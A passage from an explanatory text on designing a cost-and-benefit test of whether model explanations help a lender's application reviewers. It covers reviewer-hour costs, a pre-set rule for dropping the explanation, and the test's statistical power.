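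At five minutes per file, the four arms take about 1,060 hours, or 27 per reviewer. If an hour costs 40 euros, the test costs about 42,500 euros, and a real saving of 100 euros per application would cover this after 425 applications. Reading time matters little by comparison, since an explanation that adds 15 seconds, as SHAP did for the fraud analysts, costs 17 cents.

**Rule for dropping the explanation.** The lender should write down the rule before it sees any results. With this sample, the 95% confidence interval extends about 70 euros on either side of the estimated saving. The lender keeps the explanation only if the whole interval is above zero, which requires an estimate of more than about 70 euros. Even then, it drops the explanation if reviewers correct significantly fewer seeded errors with it, or if random reasons save as much. With only 10 reviewers in the random arm, the comparison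 with random reasons can detect only a large difference.

The rule is strict enough that an explanation that really saves 50 euros per application would pass only about three times in ten. A lender that would find a 50-euro saving worthwhile needs to test about four times as many applications. Dropping the explanation changes only the reviewers' screen, and the lender still has to produce accurate reasons for refusal notices, customers' requests and auditors.
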